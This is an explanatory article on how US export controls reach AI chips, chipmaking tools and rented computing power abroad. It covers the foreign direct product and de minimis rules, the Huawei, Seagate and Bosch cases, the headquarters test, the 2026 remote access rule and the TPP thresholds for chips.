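# Extraterritorial export controls on AI firms operating abroad

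## What are extraterritorial export controls, and which AI firms do they reach?

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country. They are extraterritorial when a state applies them to conduct, goods or people outside its territory. In artificial intelligence, they mainly concern the specialized chips that train and run large models, the technology for designing and making those chips, and the computing power that data centers sell by running them. The United States operates the widest such system. China has its own controls on technology, companies and specialists that leave the country.

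The firms these controls reach include chip designers, the factories that make their chips, server makers, data center operators and AI labs that rent computing power abroad. Many of these firms have no office in the country whose rules they must follow. It is unclear how much control the country where a firm has its headquarters (its home state) keeps once the firm's computers and staff are in another country (a host state).

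### Why a sale between two foreign countries can need a US license

An export license is a government permit for one specific export transaction. Most US exports don't require one, according to *Export Controls*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American companies. Sellers of AI chips deal mostly with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

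The EAR cover "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses, as well as purely civilian goods and some less sensitive military ones, according to BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the regulations. Officials often describe the EAR as rules on dual-use items, which is too narrow. BIS puts items of concern on a Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them have their own classification numbers. Nearly everything else is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

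An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS claims authority over it. Whether a given transaction needs a license depends on the item's classification, destination, recipient and end use. For example, a US-made laptop in a Paris shop can be subject to the EAR for its whole life and never need a license.

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, covers "all U.S. origin items wherever located" in its version of August 17, 2026. Moving such an item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. BIS can require a license for either, as it can for the first shipment out of the United States.

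Suppose a company in Texas builds an AI server and lawfully sells it to a data center in Japan. Two years later, the Japanese operator sells the server to a buyer in China. This sale is a reexport, so the Japanese seller has to work out whether it needs permission from the US government, even though neither party is American and the server never returns to the United States. The controls cover resales because otherwise a buyer who could not get a license could have a trading company in a third country place the order.

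BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for companies outside the United States, warns that a foreign seller who ignores the rule risks civil penalties and losing its eligibility to receive US exports. Losing supply is probably the greater threat to an operator that hopes to buy next year's chips.

### A state's own firms, and everybody else's

Extraterritorial controls rely on two kinds of power that discussions often conflate. A home state can bind its own firms abroad because they are incorporated under its laws, it can fine the parent company, and it has executives and assets within its jurisdiction. A supplier state can bind other countries' firms because they need something it makes or licenses.

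In 2020, BIS targeted Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, by amending the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). The rule brings certain foreign-made goods under the EAR because they are made with US technology, software or equipment. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) describes the amendment as the first use of the rule against a specific business. The companies that had to change their behavior were largely chipmakers outside the United States that wanted to keep selling to Huawei. They could not easily run their factories without American tools.

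The two powers also have different weak points. A firm that dislikes its home state's rules can try to move its headquarters or put its foreign business into a separate company. Moving doesn't help a firm that depends on a foreign supplier, because the firm would still need to find chips made without that supplier's technology. US control over the world's AI chips is therefore poor evidence of how well the United States, or any other state, could control one of its own AI labs that decided to leave.

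### Five links a state can use

According to Voetelink, international law generally requires a state that legislates for conduct abroad to have a genuine connection to the people, property or conduct it regulates. In practice, export controls rely on five connections: territory, the item itself, how the item was made, a person's nationality, and where a company has its headquarters.

Territory is the least disputed basis for US jurisdiction. Everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods that only pass through on their way from one foreign country to another. Taiwanese-made AI chips, for example, are under US authority while they are being transferred between planes in Alaska. The rules also cover knowledge. If an engineer at a Californian chip company shows controlled design technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, BIS treats this as a "deemed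 export" to the country where the colleague most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

The Texas server is an example of the item link, since its US origin alone keeps it under the EAR in Japan. BIS applies similar logic to foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled US content. Voetelink argues that such goods do not have American nationality, even though the phrase "US-origin" suggests they do, because an object cannot have a personality in international law. On this view, a state's accepted power over its nationals gives it no claim to regulate their products abroad.

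The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can bring a chip made in Taiwan under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The rule can apply when the chip was made with certain US design software or manufacturing equipment and is bound for, say, a supercomputer in China. Voetelink calls this link "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable". Because factories in Taiwan make so many of the leading AI chips, much of the American position in AI hardware depends on this link.

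The EAR restrict certain activities of "US persons" anywhere in the world, even when no US goods are involved. The term broadly covers US citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. The restricted activities concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and some kinds of military-intelligence work. An American engineer in Dubai who adapts an AI model for the military-intelligence service of a country named in the rule could break US law even if the work uses no US chips. A subsidiary incorporated in Singapore is not itself a US person, even if its parent company and half its staff are American.

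The headquarters test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on where the company is incorporated. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced AI chips to any entity, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A seller therefore needs a license to deliver such chips to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, but normally not to deliver them to an Irish-owned firm in Ireland. This requirement dates from November 17, 2023. The remote access rule of November 19, 2026 extends the test from buying chips to renting them. BIS (2026) described the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around the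 chip controls through data centers in third countries. The United States is acting here as a supplier rather than as a home state, and it uses a company's tie to China to decide how to use its power as a supplier.

A rule often depends on more than one of these links. Territory, origin and production history determine whether BIS has authority over a chip. If it does, headquarters helps determine whether a transaction in that chip needs a license. The headquarters test would not apply if the Irish subsidiary bought chips with no American connection.

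### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state's power to make rules about conduct abroad is separate from its power to enforce them there. International law allows states to make such rules on several grounds, though lawyers dispute their limits. It restricts enforcement much more tightly, normally requiring the host state's consent. The United States can make it unlawful under US law for the operator in Japan to resell the server, but it cannot send agents to Osaka to seize the server unless Japan agrees.

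BIS's own regulations reflect the difference. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to investigate outside the United States, obtain information from people there, and carry out checks before a license and after a shipment. BIS officials must do so with "due care" and, "to the extent possible", consistently with the host state's laws. The qualifier gives them some legal leeway, but in practice an inspector still needs someone to grant access to a foreign data center.

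Firms can be subject to conflicting US and foreign laws. Under the EAR, a company that obeys US rules must still obey the foreign laws that apply to it, and complying with foreign law does not excuse breaking the US rules. The provision makes no exception for cases where the two conflict.

Most enforcement therefore happens at home or through future supply. BIS can penalize a company that has money or staff in the United States, and it can cut off one that has neither. It can also obtain cooperation in advance, by attaching conditions to a license. Conditions for certain AI chip exports in the Federal Register (2026) of January 15 show how far this can go:

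- The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The applicant must hand over a list of remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, any of eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran.

A foreign operator that wants the chips has to accept the screening, which American officials can impose without entering its building.

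Since November 2026, BIS has also put pressure on foreign governments. Its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), names possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new license requirements for advanced chips. A host state can still refuse to help, but it could face these measures.

### One lab in three countries

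Suppose an AI lab has its headquarters in state A, rents chips in a data center in state B, and employs its researchers in state C. It keeps copies of its unpublished model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, in all three states.

State A has the clearest power over the company itself. It can order the parent to stop a training run and punish it at home for refusing. It can also legislate for its own citizens among the researchers in state C. It can reach the other researchers only through their employer, which can dismiss them but may have little say over whom they work for next. The servers belong to another party, and state B's courts and police decide what happens in the building that houses them.

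The chips may bring in a fourth state. If US technology went into them and A is not the United States, Washington may have authority over hardware in B that A lacks altogether. But the lab only rents the chips and never takes delivery of them, so a rule about shipments applies to the seller and the data center operator. The remote access rule covers rented access for labs whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, and it too works through whoever supplies or runs the chips. A lab whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both in other countries is outside the rule's headquarters test.

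Model weights are the hardest part of an AI system to control because they can be copied without removing the original and sent abroad without a physical shipment. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a US framework for licensing AI chips worldwide, gave certain model weights their own classification number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that BIS never enforced the framework and that the November 2026 rule removed the classification. Even for software that BIS does control, the EAR do not count every transfer as an export. Sending or storing an unclassified file under qualifying end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided that nobody intentionally stores the file in a D:5 country. If state A orders the lab to delete its copies in B and C, the order is effective only to the extent that the lab knows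 who else has a copy.

### Timeline

- **1959:** The United States introduces the original foreign direct product rule, a Cold War measure.
- **2020:** BIS turns the rule against a single company, Huawei.
- **October 2022:** BIS extends the rule to advanced chips and supercomputers for China.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **April 2026:** China intervenes in the sale to Meta of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.
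- **November 2026:** The remote access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

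## How does US law reach a chip made outside the United States?

A foreign-made product can come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because it contains American parts or because it was made with American technology. BIS applies the de minimis rule to the parts, counting the value of controlled US content in the finished product, and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to the technology. The FDPR matters more for AI chips.

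### Counting American parts

A foreign-made product's parts do not bring it under the EAR if its controlled US content is "de minimis", a legal term for an amount too small to matter. The limit is 10% of the product's value for a few embargoed destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and 25% for most others. Above the limit, Voetelink explains, BIS treats the product like one of US origin.

BIS tells companies to calculate the percentage by dividing the value of the controlled US content by the value of the finished product. Suppose a Mexican factory sells an industrial computer for $10,000, and it contains $1,500 of American parts that would need a license for the destination. The share is 15%. The computer is subject to the EAR if it is going to Iran, but this rule does not cover it if it is going to a country with the 25% threshold.

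BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* count only controlled content, defined as US-origin items that would need a license, or a license exception, to go to the product's final destination. A part can therefore count toward the total for one country and not for another. Companies must use fair market values and cannot depreciate the American parts to get under the threshold.

Some foreign-made products are subject to US export controls however small their share of controlled US content. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* lists certain high-performance computers that contain controlled American semiconductors and are going to specified countries. US arms regulations go further. Under what lawyers call the "see-through" rule, a single controlled component can keep an entire foreign-built weapon under US control. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 remote access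 rule has a similar effect, since sellers who know that chips are going to a prohibited use cannot rely on the de minimis thresholds.

A manufacturer can avoid the de minimis rule by buying its parts outside the United States. Replacing American chip-design software or chipmaking machines is much harder, and the FDPR applies to both.

### Three limits on the foreign direct product rule

The FDPR is a family of rules with a common structure. Teter, in *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, divides it into output, input, and destination or end user. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table of the versions in force on December 17, 2024, has much the same columns. In plainer terms, each version can limit:

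- **The product:** what the foreign-made item is, such as a chip above a certain computing power.
- **The technology:** which US technology, software or equipment made the item or its factory.
- **The destination:** where the item is going, who will receive it or what they will use it for.

A foreign-made item comes under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) through the foreign direct product rule only if it falls within every limit in at least one version of the rule. Voetelink points to General Prohibition Three, which then forbids anyone to ship the item from abroad without whatever license the EAR requires.

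An item meets the technology limit if it is the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, as when engineers lay out a chip with American design software. It also meets the limit if it comes from a factory that is itself a direct product of such technology, or that contains a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. One machine on a production line can be enough, even if no American part ends up in the product. Teter compares this to contamination and concludes that the technology limit does little to narrow the rule. The product and destination limits therefore matter more, and BIS has loosened both limits since 2020.

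### From Soviet-bloc controls to Huawei

The original version of the foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and took its present form in 1996. It applies only when three narrow conditions are met. The product must be one that the United States controls for national security reasons. The technology used to make it must be sensitive enough that its recipient has to promise in writing not to send it on to certain countries. The destination must be in one of three country groups, which include China, Russia and Cuba. Voetelink writes that the rule in effect controls sensitive foreign goods as if they had been made in an American factory.

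The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the largest change to the foreign direct product rule in 2020, when it wrote a version for Huawei. In May, the rule covered items that Huawei had designed and that foreign factories made with US technology or equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to almost anything made with the listed technology when Huawei was a party to the deal.

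This removed the product limit. BIS also loosened the technology limit by including American technology that it had previously controlled only lightly. The destination limit changed from a group of countries to a named buyer. This is narrower in that it excludes unlisted companies, but it applies wherever in the world a listed company takes delivery.

The rule refers to "footnote 1" of the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations that cannot receive specified items without a license, instead of naming Huawei. BIS put that footnote next to the names of Huawei and its affiliates, and it can now extend the rule to another company by adding a footnote to that company's entry. Among the footnoted entities, Teter counts more than 150 affiliated with Huawei, nearly 100 that allegedly support China's AI sector, and over a dozen chip factories. The Affiliates Rule would add companies at least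 half owned by listed firms, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it through January 10, 2027.

Teter argues that a European carmaker now cannot send a sedan to a company with one of these footnotes, even if no American has ever handled the car. This is an extreme case. The rule would apply only if the car met the technology limit, and BIS could still license the sale. But the example shows that without a product limit, BIS does not need to argue that the item itself is dangerous.

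### Advanced chips in 2022 and chipmaking tools in 2024

By early 2022, versions of the foreign-direct product rule were in two parts of the EAR. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) gathered them into section 734.9 that February. Later that month, after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS added versions for Russia, and in March it extended them to Belarus. These versions loosened the limit on which products the rule covers for two whole countries, so it applied to a wide range of foreign-made goods.

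In October 2022, BIS wrote a version of the rule for advanced computing, aimed at China. Unlike the Huawei version, it covers only certain products, a new category made up of fast AI chips and the computers that contain them. Its technology limit is looser than that of the 1959 version, so the use of common American design software could be enough for the rule to apply. A companion version for supercomputers applies to any type of product, depending on its end use, such as building or running a supercomputer in China. A new footnote 4 on the Entity List extended the Huawei approach to other Chinese organizations.

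BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the October 2022 controls and extended the limits on AI chips to destinations beyond China. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists the covered destinations as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in groups A:5 or A:6, which are closer US partners.

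The December 2024 additions mainly extended the foreign direct product rule to more products. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes two new versions of the rule for foreign-made chipmaking equipment. One applies to shipments involving companies with a new footnote 5 on the Entity List, and the other to shipments to Macau or any D:5 country. BIS also added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors, to the advanced computing version. For some chipmaking equipment, it removed the de minimis threshold, so any amount of the specified US content is enough to bring the equipment under US controls.

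Teter groups footnote 5 with footnotes 1 and 4 as having no product limit. Covington's account is more accurate, because the footnote 5 version covers chipmaking equipment and related items and would not reach the sedan. BIS also exempted shipments from some allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, where the main foreign toolmakers are. With the 2024 additions, BIS therefore claimed authority over more machines than it required licenses for.

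### Seagate's inspection machines and Bosch's software

Seagate, a hard drive maker run from California, kept supplying Huawei after the August 2020 change, when its main competitors had stopped. According to BIS's April 2023 order, Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without a license between August 2020 and September 2021.

The drives were ordinary commercial products. BIS based its case on equipment in Seagate's factories, and did not claim that the drives were dangerous or full of American parts. The equipment included laser-based systems that check disk surfaces for defects. BIS alleged that these systems were direct products of listed US technology and were essential to making the drives. Since testing equipment can be a major component of a factory, the drives met the technology limit. Huawei's footnote met the destination limit, and the rule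 had no product limit.

Seagate said in 2022 that its drives were not subject to the EAR. It then settled for $300 million, at the time the largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own. It also accepted outside audits and a five-year export ban, which BIS suspended as long as the company complied. Because Seagate settled, no court ruled on whether a machine that inspects a disk is essential to producing it.

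BIS could easily collect from Seagate because the company's management and much of its business were in the United States. BIS has since used the same rule against Bosch, an engineering group headquartered in Germany. ChinaTechNews' *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) reports that two of Bosch's German subsidiaries sold Huawei and its affiliates about $72.4 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software between 2020 and 2024. Bosch's compliance staff had wrongly concluded that the FDPR covered physical goods but not software, and the company did not act on warnings from other firms.

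In June 2026, Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36.2 million. The Justice Department declined to prosecute but took a further $11.4 million of the proceeds. Bosch said its mistakes were unintentional, and only willful violations are crimes. It had also reported itself before finishing its own investigation. The case is good evidence that a large European company takes the FDPR seriously, but it is little evidence of whether BIS would have found the sales by itself.

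### The version for AI chips

The advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(h) of the EAR, covers most high-end AI chips today. Its product limit refers to entries on the Commerce Control List. The main entry for chips, 3A090.a, depends on total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip falls under the entry if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, is at least 5.92.

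Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The density measure stops a designer from dividing one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under the threshold. According to Cleary Trade Watch, a matching entry, 4A090.a, covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain such chips. Section 734.9(h) also covers some of the technology for making them.

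The technology limit lists software and technology from the electronics, computer and telecommunications categories of the Commerce Control List. A chip falls within the limit if it is the direct product of a listed item, or if a factory made it with essential equipment that is itself the direct product of one. Chip designers rely heavily on American design software, and every leading factory uses some American equipment, so the limit excludes almost no advanced AI chips.

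Until January 2025, the destination limit would normally have excluded a sale from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia, because Malaysia was not in the listed country groups. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* changed the destination to "worldwide". In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope.

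An AI chip that meets the product and technology limits is now subject to the EAR wherever it goes. It does not need a license for every destination, because the same November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. A Taiwanese factory can normally ship such a chip to a Danish-owned hospital in Denmark without a BIS license. The chip remains under US authority after it arrives, so US rules on how its owner uses it can apply later. The remote access rule depends on this because it covers data centers in any country, but only for items subject to the EAR.

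### One chip from California to Malaysia

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it, a Mexican company builds it into a server, and a data center in Malaysia buys the server. None of the first three companies has its headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The license requirements below are those in force from November 19, 2026.

**The design goes to Taiwan.** US law applies to the design files because they are leaving the United States. The California company is the exporter and would have to apply for any license. It normally doesn't need one, because Taiwan is not among the destinations where the AI chip controls require a license.

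The factory ships the chip to Mexico. The chip has never been in the United States, so its location does not bring it under US law. Section 734.9(h) does, because the chip is above the threshold, engineers designed it with American software, and the rule covers every destination. The Taiwanese exporter is responsible for checking whether it needs a license, which it normally does not for Mexico.

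The factory must also decide how to classify the chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a. The presumption is aimed at designers who might claim that a powerful chip is below the threshold, so it changes nothing for the California company, which openly sells an AI chip. BIS (2026) describes three original ways to overcome the presumption, and the November rule left fewer of them to designers in countries that need a license for AI chips.

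When the Mexican company builds the server, the chips inside it remain under the EAR, and the server falls under the entry for computers that contain them. The FDPR covers the server, though the de minimis rule might well not have. Suppose the server sells for $300,000, including $240,000 for the Taiwanese-made chips and $10,000 for controlled parts from the United States. The chips are not of US origin, so the US share is only 3.3%, far below the 25% threshold.

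If the assembler had been in Thailand, the shipment from Taiwan could have needed a license, because Thailand is one of five countries that BIS added in November 2026 over the risk that chips would be diverted. BIS kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which can spare manufacturers from applying for each shipment.

**The server goes to Malaysia.** Malaysia is also one of the five, along with Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The Mexican company is making a reexport, so it is the one that must get any license. Whether it needs one depends on who owns the data center:

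| Headquarters of the data center's ultimate parent | Does the Mexican seller need a license? |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes, because of the destination |
| United States | Normally no, if the seller meets the reporting requirements |
| China | Yes, because of the headquarters as well as the destination |

Before November 19, only the AI Diffusion Rule's requirement covered the Malaysian-owned data center, and BIS never enforced it. The Chinese-owned data center has needed a license since 2023. Despite the American exclusion, a US-owned data center comes under the remote access rule if it rents enough computing power to Chinese companies.

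US authority continues after delivery. If the Malaysian company sells the server to another Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer, and the seller must itself apply to BIS for permission. The legal connection to the United States is the software and equipment used to make the chip, and lawyers disagree about whether that connection is enough to justify US jurisdiction under international law.

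### Huawei's own chips

BIS has also used the FDPR against chips that compete with American ones. In May 2025, it warned companies about using Ascend, a line of AI processors designed by Huawei. The risk-data company Kharon lists the warning as one of three guidance papers released with the announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule, and judges that BIS was narrowing its focus to China's access to chips.

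The guidance named three processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Its legal basis combines the FDPR with another part of the EAR, General Prohibition Ten. BIS reasoned in steps:

1. Companies probably designed the chips with listed US software or technology, or made them with equipment that came from such technology. The chips are therefore likely to be subject to the EAR, even if a Chinese factory made them for a Chinese customer.
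2. Delivering such chips to Huawei, or to another Chinese company that ordered them, required a US license. BIS had probably not granted one, so the chips were likely the product of a violation.
3. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, transport or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

A data center in the Gulf that bought Ascend processors could therefore break US law without buying anything from an American company. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so the guidance makes it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance. BIS said it did not intend to penalize companies that obtained the chips only for technical analysis, such as taking them apart.

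BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced that wording with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reflects the milder version, stating that using the chips "risks violating" the controls and may lead to prison, fines or the loss of export privileges. China objected to both versions.

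The milder wording fits the law better than a flat statement that every use is illegal. Whether a user has broken General Prohibition Ten depends on how the particular chip was made, whether it was delivered without a required license, and what the user knew. But BIS withdrew only the phrase and kept the legal theory, which has no geographical limit, so a company outside the United States still had to decide whether to risk a violation.

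The theory is weaker against chips from factories that no longer depend on American technology. If a Chinese company designed and made a chip using Chinese software and machines that were not derived from listed US technology, the FDPR would not apply, however powerful the chip was. A foreign buyer would find this hard to establish, because the relevant records belong to Huawei and its suppliers.

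## When do the rules follow a company's headquarters instead of its location?

Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US license to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. A Chinese company could still use such chips without importing them, by buying them through a subsidiary in another country or renting them from a foreign data center. BIS restricted purchases by subsidiaries in November 2023 and large-scale renting in November 2026. Both restrictions apply the headquarters test to a company and to its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain.

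### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Export Control Reform Act, as BIS summarizes it, authorizes the agency to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. When a lab in Shanghai rents chips in an Oslo data center, the chips stay in Oslo. The lab sends its code and data there and receives the results over the internet.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. BIS similarly held that a foreign customer could run a program on an American server without causing an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

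The opinions mattered much more once BIS restricted AI chips. A seller needed a license to send a single H100 to Shanghai, but a company in Shanghai could rent thousands of them from a data center in Oslo without either party needing permission. Renting is less secure than owning, because the operator can end the service and usually knows who is paying for it. But a lab that wants to train a model mainly needs computing time, which it can rent.

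### Chips bought by a foreign subsidiary

BIS first applied the headquarters test to purchases of controlled chips worldwide in its October 2023 rules, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarizes. Before then, a Chinese cloud company could have had its Irish subsidiary order the chips for a data center in Dublin.

The requirement later became hard to trace because BIS moved part of it. It was originally in section 744.23 of the EAR, which restricts particular users and uses. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to section 742.6, as part of a worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce that rule, some sellers wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

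On May 31, 2026, BIS said that the license requirement for advanced chips had never lapsed for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Its policy of non-enforcement applied only to chips for other companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created. On BIS's reading, anyone who had sold chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary without a license in the year since the rollback had probably broken the law. The guidance ends by referring companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

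BIS was more lenient toward data centers that already had the chips. "Until further notice", it would not require "bona fide operators" to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them if their activities otherwise complied with the EAR. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Without such relief, General Prohibition Ten could have made it illegal to keep running those data centers. But BIS did not define a bona fide operator, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out.

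A subsidiary abroad also has a harder time getting a license if its parent company is headquartered in China. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for some exports from the United States to China and Macau. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies located outside the D:5 countries and Macau, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting permission to receive H200s in Shanghai than in Dublin.

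### What the remote access rule requires

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written and directed the remote access rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

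The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". BIS explains in a footnote that the new term follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and simply replaces the old one. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip of the kind BIS already controlled, whether or not it runs a superhuman system.

BIS added section 744.24 to restrict what a chip may be used for, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. A supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to or for a company that the headquarters test covers. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule covers data centers in any foreign country and includes indirect access, so a Chinese lab cannot avoid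 it just by renting through a reseller in Singapore.

Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows the 2009 exemption without fully overturning it. Renting below the threshold still needs no license under section 744.24. The rule also appears not to cover data centers inside the United States, because a chip that stays in Virginia is not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. On this reading, the Shanghai lab could rent chips in Virginia without a license even if it would need one to rent the same chips in Oslo.

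According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24 covers the chips and computers in the main AI entries of the Commerce Control List, along with related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

Suppose a Norwegian company orders 1,000 H100s and tells the seller that an AI lab headquartered in Beijing will rent 800 of them. The seller knows about the prohibited use, so it needs a license before it ships. It would also need one if no one had told it this but the circumstances made such a use highly probable. BIS expects chip exporters, foundries and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau, so a seller that avoids asking takes a risk.

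Now suppose the Norwegian company buys the chips for European customers and rents 800 of them to the Beijing lab a year later. The seller did nothing wrong, but the change of use can be an in-country transfer, even if the servers stay where they are. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, then needs the license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale.

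Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily help, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the lab rented 400 chips in Norway and 400 in Sweden from one linked system, the total would be 800. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

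BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Unlike the rest of the rule, which depends mainly on who the customer is, the exception depends on what the customer runs. A company could rent a cluster for recommendations and use some of it to train a language model, and an operator that cannot see its customers' workloads might not notice.

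Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Applying by then is not enough. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews license applications under the new section case by case, which is more favorable than the presumption of denial that a Chinese subsidiary faces when buying the same chips.

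The rule is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS accepts comments until January 19, 2027. News coverage through early December 2026 reported no amendment.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The technical notes to the Commerce Control List entry for AI chips give the exact formula for TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in running a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies.

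The H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but the bit length is half as large, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 at both lengths. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

BIS adds up the TPP of each chip to get the total for a group. This method appears in the instructions for license applicants, which are reprinted on CustomsMobile, a site for customs and trade regulations. At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the threshold of 12,000,000.

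Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2,250 trillion ordinary 16-bit operations per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. Its TPP is about 36,000, so only about 333 chips reach the threshold. Nvidia also sells chips of that generation in racks of 72, and five of those racks would be enough.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
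|---|---|---|
| A chip just at the 4,800 control threshold | 4,800 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| A chip at the January 2026 ceiling for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 571 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold. A fixed limit makes sense if BIS is concerned about how capable a model a given amount of computing power can produce, but less sense if it wants to keep Chinese labs a certain distance behind American ones, since the largest American clusters keep growing.

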